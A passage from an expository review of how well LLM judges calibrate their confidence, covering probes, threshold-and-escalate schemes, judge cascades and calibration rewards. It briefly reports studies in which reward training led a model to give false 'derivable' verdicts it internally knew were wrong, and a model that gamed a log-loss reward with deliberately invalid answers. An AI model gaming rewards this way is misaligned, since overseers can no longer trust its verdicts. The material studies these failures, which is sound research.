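*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 350 comparisons from JudgeBench. It measured confidence as a stated number, as agreement across ten runs, and from the token probabilities of the two options. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for some of the models. The accuracy figures come from the runs in which the models stated their confidence.

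| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, ten runs | ECE, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 77% | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42% | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20% | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

GPT-4o was badly overconfident by all three measures. Its confidence and DeepSeek-R1's both clustered between 90% and 100%, well above the accuracy of those verdicts. Newer models have since replaced all 14, so the figures don't describe today's best judges.

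They may also overstate the problem. Guessing would be right half the time, but Mistral-Nemo was right on only 20% of comparisons. Perhaps a verdict counted as correct only if the judge was right with the two answers in either order. That would lower accuracy but not the judge's confidence in each verdict. The Llama 70B judge that Radharapu and colleagues tested was right on 64% of a larger set of JudgeBench comparisons. Its stated confidence was also far better calibrated than that of Llama-3.3-70B in the table.

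As a remedy, Tian, Han and colleagues showed one judge the other judges' verdicts and explanations. This cut the ECE of Qwen3-235B from 0.118 to 0.064 but raised GPT-4o's from 0.393 to 0.441. It also requires running a panel of judges, which takes much more compute than asking a single judge in a different way.

### Asking for a probability

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compared readouts from GPT-5 as it judged 490 pairs of chatbot responses. One was its answer to "What is the probability that A is better than B?" Another was the token probability of A when it had to name a winner. The table sorts the pairs by the probability given to A and shows how often A really was better.

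| Range | Asked: average probability | Asked: A was better | Tokens: average probability | Tokens: A was better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 17% | 12% | 3% | 31% |
| 20–40% | 29% | 41% | 31% | 57% |
| 40–60% | 43% | 53% | 50% | 38% |
| 60–80% | 69% | 46% | 69% | 36% |
| 80–100% | 88% | 76% | 98% | 61% |

The average gap between probability and outcome was 0.12 when Landesberg asked the judge for a number and 0.27 when using token probabilities. Both averages count every probability range equally, however few pairs it contains. Most token probabilities fell in the top and bottom ranges, where the gaps were about 0.37 and 0.29, so weighting each range by its number of pairs would probably raise their average gap.

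Asking GPT-5 to state a probability also separated the extremes better than using its token probabilities. With stated probabilities, A was better 12% of the time in the lowest range and 76% in the highest, compared with 31% and 61% with token probabilities. So GPT-5 could express some doubt that its token probabilities didn't show. Its stated probabilities were still unreliable in the middle, where A was better less than half the time when GPT-5 gave it a 69% chance.

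A judge's uncertainty estimates can be useful even when they are badly calibrated. In a separate test on 500 prompts, Landesberg asked the judge for a 95% confidence interval around each score. The intervals were too narrow and covered only 74% of cases. But on prompts with wider intervals, the judge tended to lose more by picking the wrong response (a correlation of 0.26). The margin between its top two scores was almost uncorrelated with this loss (0.01), mainly because the top scores nearly always tied.

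A model's stated confidence may reflect something other than its chance of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested four non-reasoning models that could later stand by an answer or abstain. The models' stated confidence predicted this decision much better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. Calibrated token probabilities tracked correctness more closely than stated confidence did. Landesberg used uncalibrated token probabilities and a different task, so the two results don't necessarily conflict, but neither stated confidence nor token probability is always the better measure.

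### How a linear probe works

A probe bypasses the judge's output. Radharapu and colleagues built theirs in four steps:

1. They ran the judge on comparisons with known answers and saved its activations at the last token, taken from one layer near the middle of the network. This gives a vector $h$ of several thousand numbers for each verdict.
2. They labelled each verdict $y = 1$ if it was right and $y = 0$ if it was wrong.
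3. They fitted weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$ came as close as possible to these labels, using the Brier score as the loss.
4. They ran the judge on new comparisons and used $\hat{y}$, limited to between 0 and 1, as its confidence.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so training the probe on it rewards calibration. Unlike recalibration, the probe can also assign different probabilities to two verdicts with the same output confidence if their hidden states differ.

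The researchers trained the probes on 4,000 comparisons from the PPE datasets, half with a checkable answer and half with human preferences. They tested them on the remaining PPE comparisons and on two benchmarks not in the training data, JudgeBench and RewardBench. The method doesn't change the judge, and the probe needs only one run per verdict, which takes about a tenth of the compute of measuring agreement across ten runs.

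### Better calibration, little better ranking

The tests covered three ordinary models prompted to judge, along with their J1 versions. Each cell below gives the ECE of stated confidence, then the ECE of the probe.

| Judge | PPE Correctness | Human preferences | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.174 → 0.075 | 0.166 → 0.093 | 0.188 → 0.119 | 0.038 → 0.145 |
| J1 Llama 8B | 0.213 → 0.069 | 0.188 → 0.066 | 0.263 → 0.135 | 0.007 → 0.190 |
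| Llama 70B | 0.131 → 0.025 | 0.121 → 0.047 | 0.145 → 0.077 | 0.045 → 0.067 |
| J1 Llama 70B | 0.074 → 0.018 | 0.120 → 0.039 | 0.155 → 0.074 | 0.078 → 0.140 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.108 → 0.028 | 0.194 → 0.077 | 0.107 → 0.059 | 0.027 → 0.106 |
| J1 Qwen 32B | 0.105 → 0.039 | 0.195 → 0.072 | 0.113 → 0.048 | 0.043 → 0.128 |

For every judge, the probe was better calibrated on the first three sets but worse on RewardBench, where it was too cautious. J1 Llama 70B was right on 94% of RewardBench comparisons. If underconfidence accounts for the whole error of 0.14, the probe's average confidence there was about 80%. The probe was probably too cautious because it learned from harder comparisons, on which judges were wrong more often. If so, a few labelled examples from RewardBench might be enough to correct it.

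Probes helped less with gpt-oss-20b. On JudgeBench, its ECE was about the same with the probe (0.126) as with stated confidence (0.127).

Radharapu and colleagues also measured the probe's AUROC on JudgeBench, because a low ECE doesn't show that a probe can find the judge's mistakes. The AUROC was 0.71 for Qwen 32B and 0.58 for Llama 70B, about the same as for stated confidence (0.69 and 0.58) but well above that for token probabilities, which were close to chance for both judges.

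These judges therefore held usable uncertainty that their token probabilities didn't show, but they could already state nearly all of it when asked. Some of what the probe picked up may not have been hidden, because the prompts told the judges to voice any doubt in their reasoning, partly so that the probe could use this hedging. For Llama 8B, the probe's AUROC was only 0.52, so its lower calibration error wouldn't help anyone find that judge's mistakes on JudgeBench.

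Evidence from models answering questions is also mixed. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reviews several studies and concludes that poor stated confidence is a "readout failure", meaning that the model has an informative internal signal but its stated confidence doesn't reflect it accurately. But hidden states don't always contain more information than the output. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a probe on activations just before the answer had an AUROC of 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 of the model's calibrated confidence.

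When a probe finds usable uncertainty in a model's hidden states, a developer can train the model to state it. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) did this with Qwen3-14B on trivia questions, and the trained model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.031 on questions like those in training. Without this training, the model's stated confidence averaged over 90%, while its accuracy was mostly between 70% and 80%.

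### Probes that pick the better response

A probe can also predict which response people prefer, rather than whether the judge's verdict is right. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested this in *Opening LLM Judges* on 50 open-weight judges and eight benchmarks. The most striking result came from the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse response is the one that looks better. The judges' verdicts, averaged over both orders of the responses, matched the human label 45.6% of the time, worse than guessing. A probe on their hidden states reached 84.6%.

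Much of this gain came from surface features. On this benchmark, always choosing the shorter response is right 79.9% of the time, and a probe trained on the benchmark's labels can learn that rule. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length, position, formatting and other surface features before fitting the probe, its accuracy fell to 68.6%, losing about two-fifths of the gain. The rest seems real, because the same procedure with shuffled labels gave only 50.7%.

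The gain also varied by benchmark and was largest where response length alone predicted the human label well. The rank correlation between the gain and length's predictive accuracy was 0.90 across the eight benchmarks. On JudgeBench, where length barely predicts the label, a smaller probe was right 54.0% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the verdicts averaged over both orders. The probes also gave no advantage on two sets where judges scored one response at a time, and a probe trained on one benchmark did not work on another without new labels.

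This smaller probe works out what verdict the judge would give if it stopped at each layer, and fits one weight per layer. To test abstention with it, Mukherjee and Sitaram ranked comparisons by confidence, accepted only the most confident ones, and averaged accuracy over every possible share accepted. As a baseline, they ranked the judge's own verdicts by margin, the gap between its support for the two responses.

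| Benchmark | Verdict accuracy | With abstention | Probe accuracy | With abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.456 | 0.431 | 0.758 | 0.822 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.684 | 0.744 | 0.840 | 0.921 |
| MT-Bench | 0.697 | 0.780 | 0.739 | 0.823 |
| JudgeBench | 0.545 | 0.567 | 0.540 | 0.555 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.582 | 0.622 | 0.563 | 0.592 |

The probe picks its own winner as well as giving a confidence, and its lead on LLMBar (0.822 against 0.431) comes mostly from picking better. Abstention raised the probe's accuracy there by 6 points and lowered the judge's by 2 or 3. On MT-Bench it raised both by 8 points. The judge's own margin was therefore a reasonable guide to its mistakes on most benchmarks, but it was misleading on LLMBar, where the judge was, if anything, more confident when it wrongly chose the better-looking response.

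The study also compared the small probe with full fine-tuning on the same 3,349 labels. The probe raised the accuracy of Mistral-Small-24B from 70.0% to 75.3%, while fine-tuning lowered it to 65.9%. The loss came from safety comparisons, where accuracy fell from 71.6% to 56.9%. On the other comparisons, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 69.0% to 71.5%, still below the probe's 78.1%. The researchers used standard settings and didn't tune them, so this isn't evidence that probes beat good fine-tuning. With 256 labels and four other judges, LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning, reached 72.4%, compared with 63.4% for the probe and 55.0% for the original verdicts.

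### Before and after training

A successful probe shows that a judge's hidden states contain recoverable information, but not that training left this information intact. Suppose a probe had an AUROC of 0.80 before the judge's training and a new one has 0.65 afterwards. A researcher who studied only the trained judge would find a working probe but miss that the advantage over chance had halved. Mukherjee and Sitaram add that a probe can decode information the judge didn't use to reach its verdict.

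For judges, the J1 results come closest to a before-and-after test. On JudgeBench, the probe's AUROC went from 0.52 to 0.55 after J1 training for Llama 8B, from 0.58 to 0.63 for the 70B model, and from 0.71 to 0.69 for Qwen. Correctness rewards don't seem to have erased the signal, but with 620 comparisons, differences of two or three points could easily be chance. The comparison is also imperfect because training changed some of the verdicts, so the two probes in each pair were tested on different sets of mistakes.

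Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, ran a cleaner test by asking a 3-billion-parameter model whether a conclusion followed from given facts and rules. During training, the model received a fixed reward for answering "derivable" without a valid proof. It received a reward for "underivable" only if it also listed everything that did follow and a program accepted the list. Before training, the program accepted 77% of the model's lists, so the reward for "underivable" had to be about 1.3 times the fixed reward for that answer to be worth attempting.

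When the reward clearly favoured answering "derivable", the model learned to give that answer on at least 80% of the puzzles where it was false. Yet a linear probe fitted before the training could still recover the right answer from the model's hidden states. This is good evidence that a reward can change a model's verdict without erasing what the model represents about the puzzle. However, the reward favoured one particular answer rather than certainty in general, and the probe recovered the correct answer, not the model's degree of doubt.

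Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of training that rewarded correct answers to school maths problems. They planted arithmetic errors in its solutions and trained probes to detect them. The probes' AUROC stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 for one type of error and was just as stable for two others. The clearest internal change was at the final answer, not in the reasoning steps. However, the first measurement came after 200 training steps, and the training was fairly gentle, raising accuracy only from 58.0% to 61.3%. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), similar training still harmed the output, raising Qwen3-8B's calibration error on competition problems from 0.312 to 0.362.

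Supervised training may be more likely than reinforcement learning to erase a judge's internal uncertainty. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compared models' internal features before and after each kind of training, and found that supervised training erased many of them while reinforcement learning kept most. It looked at features in general, so it doesn't show which ones carry uncertainty.

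No one seems to have run the full test, which is to fit probes to a judge's hidden states before and after training it with, say, a consistency reward. Because training changes which verdicts are wrong, both probes should predict something fixed, such as which response is better or how human raters split. It would also help to apply the old probe to the trained judge. If the old probe fails but a new probe works as well as the old one did before training, the information is still recoverable but encoded differently. If the new probe also does worse, training has probably destroyed some of the information, or at least put it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

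## Trust or Escalate: accepting confident verdicts and sending the rest to people

Once a developer can measure a judge's confidence, from its token probabilities or from a probe on its hidden states, they can accept the verdicts above some confidence threshold and send the rest to people. This is an example of selective prediction, which is much older than language models. Chow (1970) worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify an input. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as having a person check, the best rule is to accept only answers that are at least 90% likely to be right. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) analysed the trade-off between the share of cases a system decides by itself, called coverage, and its error rate on those cases.

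Chow's rule assumes that the judge's probabilities are accurate. In the earlier example of 10,000 comparisons, the judge with inflated confidence gave 90% confidence to its verdicts on hard comparisons, though only 57.5% of them were right. A 90% confidence threshold would therefore accept all of those verdicts.

### Fitting the threshold on labelled cases

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, find the threshold from comparisons that people have already labelled. The user chooses a tolerable rate of disagreement with people, $\alpha$, and the method looks for a threshold $\lambda$ such that

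$$P(\text{verdict matches the human label} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \lambda) \ge 1-\alpha$$

If several people rated a comparison, the human label is the majority choice. An unlucky sample of labelled cases could still produce a threshold that is too low. The user also sets a limit, $\delta$, on the chance of this happening, and the experiments set it to 10%.

The fitting usually used 500 labelled comparisons and works like this:

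1. Start with a strict threshold. Count the $n$ verdicts that pass it and the $k$ of those that disagree with people.
2. Calculate how high the true disagreement rate could plausibly be, given those counts:

$$R^{+} = \sup\{R : P(\text{Bin}(n,R) \le k) \ge \delta\}$$

3. If $R^{+}$ is no higher than $\alpha$, lower the threshold a little and repeat. At the first failure, stop and keep the last threshold that passed.

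Suppose the target for the 10,000 comparisons is 90% agreement. A random sample of 500 would include about 300 easy comparisons, on which the calibrated judge makes about 15 errors. A threshold that accepts only the easy comparisons has an observed error rate of 5% and an $R^{+}$ of 7.0%, so it passes because $R^{+}$ is below the 10% limit. Lowering the threshold to admit the hard comparisons raises the total to 100 errors in 500 and $R^{+}$ to 22.5%, so the search stops. With the higher threshold, the judge decides 6,000 of the 10,000 comparisons, with about 300 errors, and people decide the other 4,000.

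The gap between 5% and 7.0% arises because there are only 300 relevant cases. With a target of 95%, the method would have accepted no verdicts, even though 95% of those 6,000 are right.

### A saturated judge passes everything or nothing

The saturated judge gives 0.99 to all 10,000 verdicts, so any threshold lets through either all of them or none.

| Judge and target | Accepted | Errors among them | Sent to people |
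|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated or inflated, 90% | 6,000 | 300 | 4,000 |
| Saturated, 75% | 10,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Saturated, 90% | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |

The inflated judge does as well as the calibrated one because ranking its verdicts by confidence gives the same order, and the method finds a different threshold for it. For the saturated judge, the 90% guarantee still holds, but only because it no longer applies to any verdicts.

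Coverage collapsed similarly in one of Jung and colleagues' baselines, which used Mistral-7B, a small model, as the only judge and took the lowest threshold at which the observed disagreement met the target. Coverage was 5.6% on summaries with a 90% target and zero on chatbot responses with an 85% target.

### Recalibration doesn't improve the trade-off

If $g$ is a strictly increasing function, then

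$$c \ge \lambda \quad\text{exactly when}\quad g(c) \ge g(\lambda)$$

Applying a strictly increasing function $g$ to every confidence $c$, and moving the threshold to match, accepts exactly the same verdicts, with the same errors. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive slope are both such functions. A team that fits its threshold on labelled cases therefore gains nothing by recalibrating this way first. Recalibration is useful when people act on the confidence value itself, as in Chow's rule.

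Recalibration can do harm if the fitted function is nearly flat, because it then gives nearly every verdict the same confidence. In the recalibration tests that Afrin and Shihab published in September 2026, the slope fell to almost zero in 20% of the Platt fits.

Those tests covered 1,176 transfers of a correction from one kind of task to another. The harm already described for eight small judges may understate the risk for better ones. For four newer judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted on another task worsened the Brier score in 55% of cases. It also worsened Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 0.052 on average, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new task improved it by the same amount. Afrin and Shihab suggest that stronger judges start with better probabilities, so a borrowed correction can do more harm.

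Without labels from the new task, the best option was to fit a single temperature on the other seven tasks together, which did harm in 17% of cases. The difference in the judge's accuracy between two tasks was a poor warning sign of harm, because its correlation with the change in Brier score was only 0.25, and 0.09 when a different model had written the answers.

Recalibrating confidence scores can also make decisions worse if the threshold stays the same. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, Platt scaling fitted on the other tasks cut coverage from 74% to 37% and raised the average penalty per decision from 0.507 to 0.728, on a scale where escalating a case carries a penalty of 0.5.

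### Confidence from simulated raters

A better trade-off requires a confidence measure that ranks the verdicts better. Jung and colleagues' measure, Simulated Annotators, imitates a panel of human raters. Before the judge compares the two responses, the prompt shows it five examples of one rater's past choices. The method repeats this with examples from four other raters and averages the five sets of probabilities, so confidence is low when the simulated raters disagree.

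The table shows the results on AlpacaEval, a set of responses to everyday instructions.

| Judge | Confidence measure | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | Token probability | 0.217 | 0.642 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Stated number | 0.215 | 0.550 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Simulated raters | 0.095 | 0.723 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Simulated raters, random choices | 0.113 | 0.705 |
| Mistral-7B | Token probability | 0.374 | 0.457 |
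| Mistral-7B | Stated number | 0.414 | 0.490 |
| Mistral-7B | Simulated raters | 0.075 | 0.632 |

Mistral's token probabilities appear to be close to 100% for nearly every verdict, since its accuracy (61.8%) and expected calibration error (ECE) add up to 99%. They were also slightly worse than chance at ranking correct verdicts above incorrect ones. Measuring confidence by varying the examples in the prompt ranked them modestly better than chance. Recalibrating the token probabilities could not have done this, because it rescales the scores without changing their order.

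It's less clear that the method works by imitating people. One version replaced the raters' choices with random ones and kept about four-fifths of GPT-4's improvement on AlpacaEval. Much of the benefit there seems to come from checking whether the verdict stays the same when the prompt changes. On a set of summaries, though, the random choices hardly improved the ranking (an AUROC of 0.734, compared with 0.731 for token probability and 0.755 for real choices).

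### From cheap judges to expensive ones

Jung and colleagues then put three judges in a cascade, each with its own fitted confidence threshold. Mistral-7B judges each comparison first. If its confidence is below its threshold, the comparison goes to GPT-3.5, and then to GPT-4 by the same rule. If GPT-4's confidence is also below its threshold, the system abstains.

In the table below, "target met" is the share of 1,000 random splits of the data in which the accepted verdicts reached the target.

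| Method | Summaries, 90% target: coverage | Target met | Chatbot responses, 85% target: coverage | Target met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, all verdicts | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, confidence at face value | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, threshold from observed disagreement | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Cascade, threshold from $R^{+}$ | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The third row shows why the method needs an upper bound. A threshold that only just meets the target on the labelled cases will miss it on new ones about half the time. With the bound, the cascade met both targets in about 91% of splits, consistent with the 90% minimum set by a $\delta$ of 10%, and coverage stayed about the same.

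GPT-4 decided only 17.5% of the accepted chatbot comparisons. The cascade still cost 2.8 times as much as running GPT-4 once on everything, because each judge needed five runs. With one run per judge, it cost 0.66 times as much as GPT-4, and coverage fell only from 63.2% to 60.9%. In another test the target was 80%, above the 77.8% GPT-4 achieved on its own. A cascade of three weaker models met it in 91% of splits, covering 68% of comparisons at an eighth of GPT-4's cost.

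### Searching the web before abstaining

A judge may be unsure because it lacks a fact that it could look up. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, who also developed SCOPE, tested such lookups in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), using small judges that decide whether an answer to a factual question is correct. If the entropy of the verdict is too high, the system searches the web, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks again. It abstains if the second verdict fails a separate threshold. The researchers fit both thresholds together on 1,000 labelled cases.

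With a tolerated error rate of 20%, searching raised Qwen3-8B's coverage from 7% to 82% on the NQ-Open question set and Llama-3.1-8B's from 40% to 85% on HotpotQA. In 14% to 29% of cases, the judge was less certain after searching. Average error stayed at or below the tolerated rate for every combination of judge and question set.

Strict targets were much harder to meet. With a tolerated error rate of 5%, coverage was between 0% and 21%, and on NQ-Open it was never above 1%.

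The proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, while the main results use the best pair from a search over many. Badshah and colleagues also report a more cautious version that corrects for the search. To check whether the thresholds still worked when web results changed, they reran the same searches three months later. The searches returned largely different pages, but error rates on the two question sets they retested were still below the targets.

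### Choosing among more than two responses

Developers often want to pick the best of ten or twenty responses. Confidence is harder to use in this case because the judge has to spread its probability over all the responses, so even a clear winner may get a modest share. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* that as the number of responses grew, a higher top probability no longer reliably meant better agreement with people.

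Their method first shortlists the top $k$ in the judge's ranking, using labelled cases to find a $k$ that includes the human favourite at least 90% of the time. It then picks a winner from the shortlist only if the judge's top choice leads the runner-up by more than a threshold. As in *Trust or Escalate*, the threshold is fitted so that the pick is right at least 90% of the time when the favourite is on the list. Together these give a target of 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% agreement.

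With ten responses and gpt-oss-120b as the judge, accepting every verdict gave 54% to 60% agreement. The shortlist method covered 64% to 72% of cases and met the 81% target in at least 95% of random splits. A single threshold on the same kind of lead covered 50% to 58% of cases and met the target in only 72% to 79% of splits. Cascades of three judges raised coverage on summaries to between 77% and 81%.

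The combined guarantee needs the extra assumption that the human favourite is more likely to be on the shortlist when the judge's lead is larger. The data support this, but nothing ensures it. The single threshold's failures are also puzzling, because testing thresholds in a fixed order should limit the risk to $\delta$ even if errors don't rise steadily as the threshold falls. A poor ranking ought to reduce coverage without breaking the guarantee.

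### Escalating to a stronger AI judge

People are slow and expensive, so many systems send doubtful cases to a better model instead. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested a cascade that starts with JEV, a commercial typed decision model that writes no text. JEV compares the responses in both orders, and GPT-6 takes over if JEV's average confidence is too low. JEV costs 0.36% as much as GPT-6.

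| Test | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Sent to GPT-6 | Cost relative to GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 1,340 pairs | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench, 270 pairs | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| Live test, 570 new pairs | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74% | 76% |

On JudgeBench, the cascade kept 99% of GPT-6's accuracy but cut the cost by only a third. The saving is large only where JEV can handle most cases.

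How well the cascade works also depends on the first judge's confidence. With GPT-4.1 mini in place of JEV, the fitted threshold accepted only 8% of JudgeBench pairs, so the cascade cost 98% as much as GPT-6 alone. With Gemini 3 Flash, the threshold accepted 80% of pairs, but the cascade was 4.4 points less accurate than GPT-6. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), an even weaker first judge escalated between 92% and 100% of cases. When it kept any, choosing them by confidence worked about as well as choosing them at random.

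A confidence threshold can't catch the errors that the first judge makes confidently. When the worse response was more elaborately written, 7.9% of JEV's verdicts with confidence above 0.9 were wrong, compared with 1.5% when the better response was more elaborate. A second AI judge may not catch such errors either. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast decision models, reports that when judges graded responses against written criteria and JEV was confidently wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts made the same mistake. Consistent with this, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that cascades starting with JEV saved money but added at most 3.7 points of accuracy over the best single judge. To find these shared errors, an organisation needs people to check some of the confident verdicts too.

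Escalation can also happen during training. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) use a fast reward model to compare responses during RLHF and send uncertain pairs to a slower judge that reasons before it decides. They count only epistemic uncertainty, measured by how far a pair lies from the reward model's training data, because a stronger judge can't settle a real split in human preferences. With the same number of calls to the stronger judge, this gave more accurate preferences and better training results than choosing pairs at random.

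### MagicSchool's unanimous panels

MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, uses agreement across repeated runs to decide what its analysts should read. Its 21 AI judges, called evaluators, each look for one kind of failure, such as a factual error or excessive praise. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how false alarms overwhelmed the analysts. Over six months the evaluators reported 140,000 failures, and a second model failed to confirm 94% of them.

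To address this, the company began running the same judge up to five times and raising an alert only if every run returned "fail". The first "pass" ends the process, so most responses need only about one run. Split verdicts go into a lower-priority record. The company also changed some of the judge models and rewrote the instructions so that only a clear failure counted as a "fail".

On a test set of 2,482 responses, the number of alerts fell from 4,002 to 88. Precision, the share of alerts that were real failures, rose from 0.6% (24 of 4,002) to 48.9% (43 of 88). The new setup also caught all 570 severe failures written to test it.

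Rohlfs and colleagues credit the new instructions with most of the improvement, and unanimity was probably not the main cause. In an early test with the instructions unchanged, going from one run to three reduced alerts by about 40% on three evaluators. But five evaluators in the final setup use only one run, including one for reading level whose alert rate fell from 11.3% to zero. The precision figures are only roughly comparable, because the researchers tuned the evaluators on the same test set and used different procedures to check the alerts before and after.

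Repeated runs help when false alarms vary from run to run. If a judge has a 55% chance of failing an acceptable response, five independent runs will all fail it only 5% of the time. But if training makes the judge more repeatable and raises that chance to 96%, as three rounds of majority rewards did in the earlier idealized calculation, all five runs will fail the same response 82% of the time. Requiring unanimity then removes few of the false alarms, although a unanimous verdict looks the same in both cases.

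Even an ordinary judge can repeat a mistake on every run. MagicSchool's evaluator for incomplete responses used five runs, and all 20 of its remaining alerts were false.

Requiring unanimity also misses real failures that the judge detects in most runs but not all. If each run has an 80% chance of detecting a failure, a panel of five will miss it 67% of the time. MagicSchool accepts this because the alerts only guide later product changes, and Rohlfs and colleagues advise against using the rule for front-line moderation.

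### What the guarantee leaves open

The guarantee on a threshold fitted to labelled cases holds only if future cases resemble them. Small differences may be harmless. When Jung and colleagues fitted thresholds on responses from one group of chatbots and tested them on another group's, the targets still held in more than 90% of runs. But Li, Miao and colleagues fitted one threshold on 96 pairs, only 32 of them from JudgeBench, with GPT-5.6 as the second judge. On new JudgeBench pairs, the cascade was 4.8 points less accurate than GPT-5.6 alone, though the rule was supposed to limit the loss to two points. Fitting the threshold on about 100 labels, with a margin for sampling error, cut the risk of exceeding that limit from about 45% to about 5%.

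The assumption is less likely to hold when a model is trained on the judge's verdicts. The model's outputs keep changing, and training rewards responses that the judge confidently overrates. Labelled cases from the start of training may contain few of these responses, so the developer would need to keep collecting new cases.

The guarantee also applies only to the average over all accepted verdicts. The 300 errors among the 6,000 verdicts accepted from the 10,000 comparisons could be spread across topics, or they could all be on medical questions. In the second case, if 600 of the accepted verdicts were on medical questions, the judge would be wrong on half of those and still meet the 90% target.

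A verdict can agree with human labels and still be wrong. Li, Miao and colleagues had a person re-check 26 answers on which both JEV and GPT-6 disagreed with the labels of HaluEval, a factual benchmark. In 24 of them, the evidence didn't support the label. A threshold fitted to such labels would treat some correct verdicts as errors and could accept verdicts that repeat the labels' mistakes.

People may not settle the escalated cases either. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human ratings for each of their chatbot comparisons. On average, 90% of raters agreed with the majority on the comparisons the judges accepted, compared with 82% on those the judges declined. This is a good sign for the confidence measure, because it picked out cases that people also find hard. But at that rate, a single reviewer per case would disagree with the majority on more than 700 of the 4,000 escalated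 comparisons, over twice the number of errors among the 6,000 that the judge decided alone.

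## RLCR and calibrated decision rewards: paying for accurate confidence

A threshold can only use the uncertainty that a judge still expresses. The training methods behind J1 and similar judges don't reward expressing it accurately. Adding such a reward is easy, but it might reduce accuracy, since a model could earn reward by accurately reporting that it is unsure instead of by answering correctly.

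In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues at MIT describe RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which they designed to avoid that problem. Their models answered questions, but the same reward applies unchanged to judges, because a verdict is also an answer that can be right or wrong.

### The RLCR reward

The model writes its reasoning, an answer, a short analysis of what could be wrong, and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

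$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. At 10% confidence, they earn 0.19 and −0.01.

Suppose the answer has a probability $p$ of being right. The expected reward is

$$p\,[1-(1-q)^2] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The term $(q-p)^2$ is zero only when $q = p$, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Its average reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the best answer to give is still the one most likely to be right.

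If a judge has a 60% chance of being right when it picks A, picking A and stating 60% confidence gives an average reward of 0.36. Picking A and stating 99% gives 0.21, and picking B and stating 40% gives 0.16. With a correctness-only reward, picking A gives an average of 0.60 whatever confidence the judge states.

### How large the penalty can be

Some proper scoring rules, such as log loss, cannot replace the squared error. Log loss adds $\ln q$ to the reward for a right answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. The table shows the expected reward for a model that states its true chance of being right.

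| Chance of being right | RLCR | Squared error counted twice | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With log loss, a model that has a 50% chance of being right gets an average reward of −0.19 if it gives its best answer and states 50% confidence. It can guarantee a reward of 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

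To rule this out, at every confidence $q$, the penalty for a right answer must exceed the penalty for a wrong answer by no more than the reward for being right. With squared error, the difference is $(1-q)^2 - q^2 = 1-2q$, which is never more than 1. With log loss, it is $\ln\frac{1-q}{q}$, which grows without bound as $q$ approaches zero. RLCR only just meets the condition, and giving the squared error a weight above 1 would break it.

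Damani and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a toy task. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, or could give an invalid answer. When trained with the squared error, the model was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. When trained with log loss, it learned to give the invalid answer at 0% confidence nearly every time, which gave it zero accuracy and perfect calibration. On real questions, the log-loss model didn't do this and was only slightly worse than the RLCR model.

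Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, did find such collapses on real questions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on a version of HotpotQA with some of the paragraphs missing. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several paragraphs.

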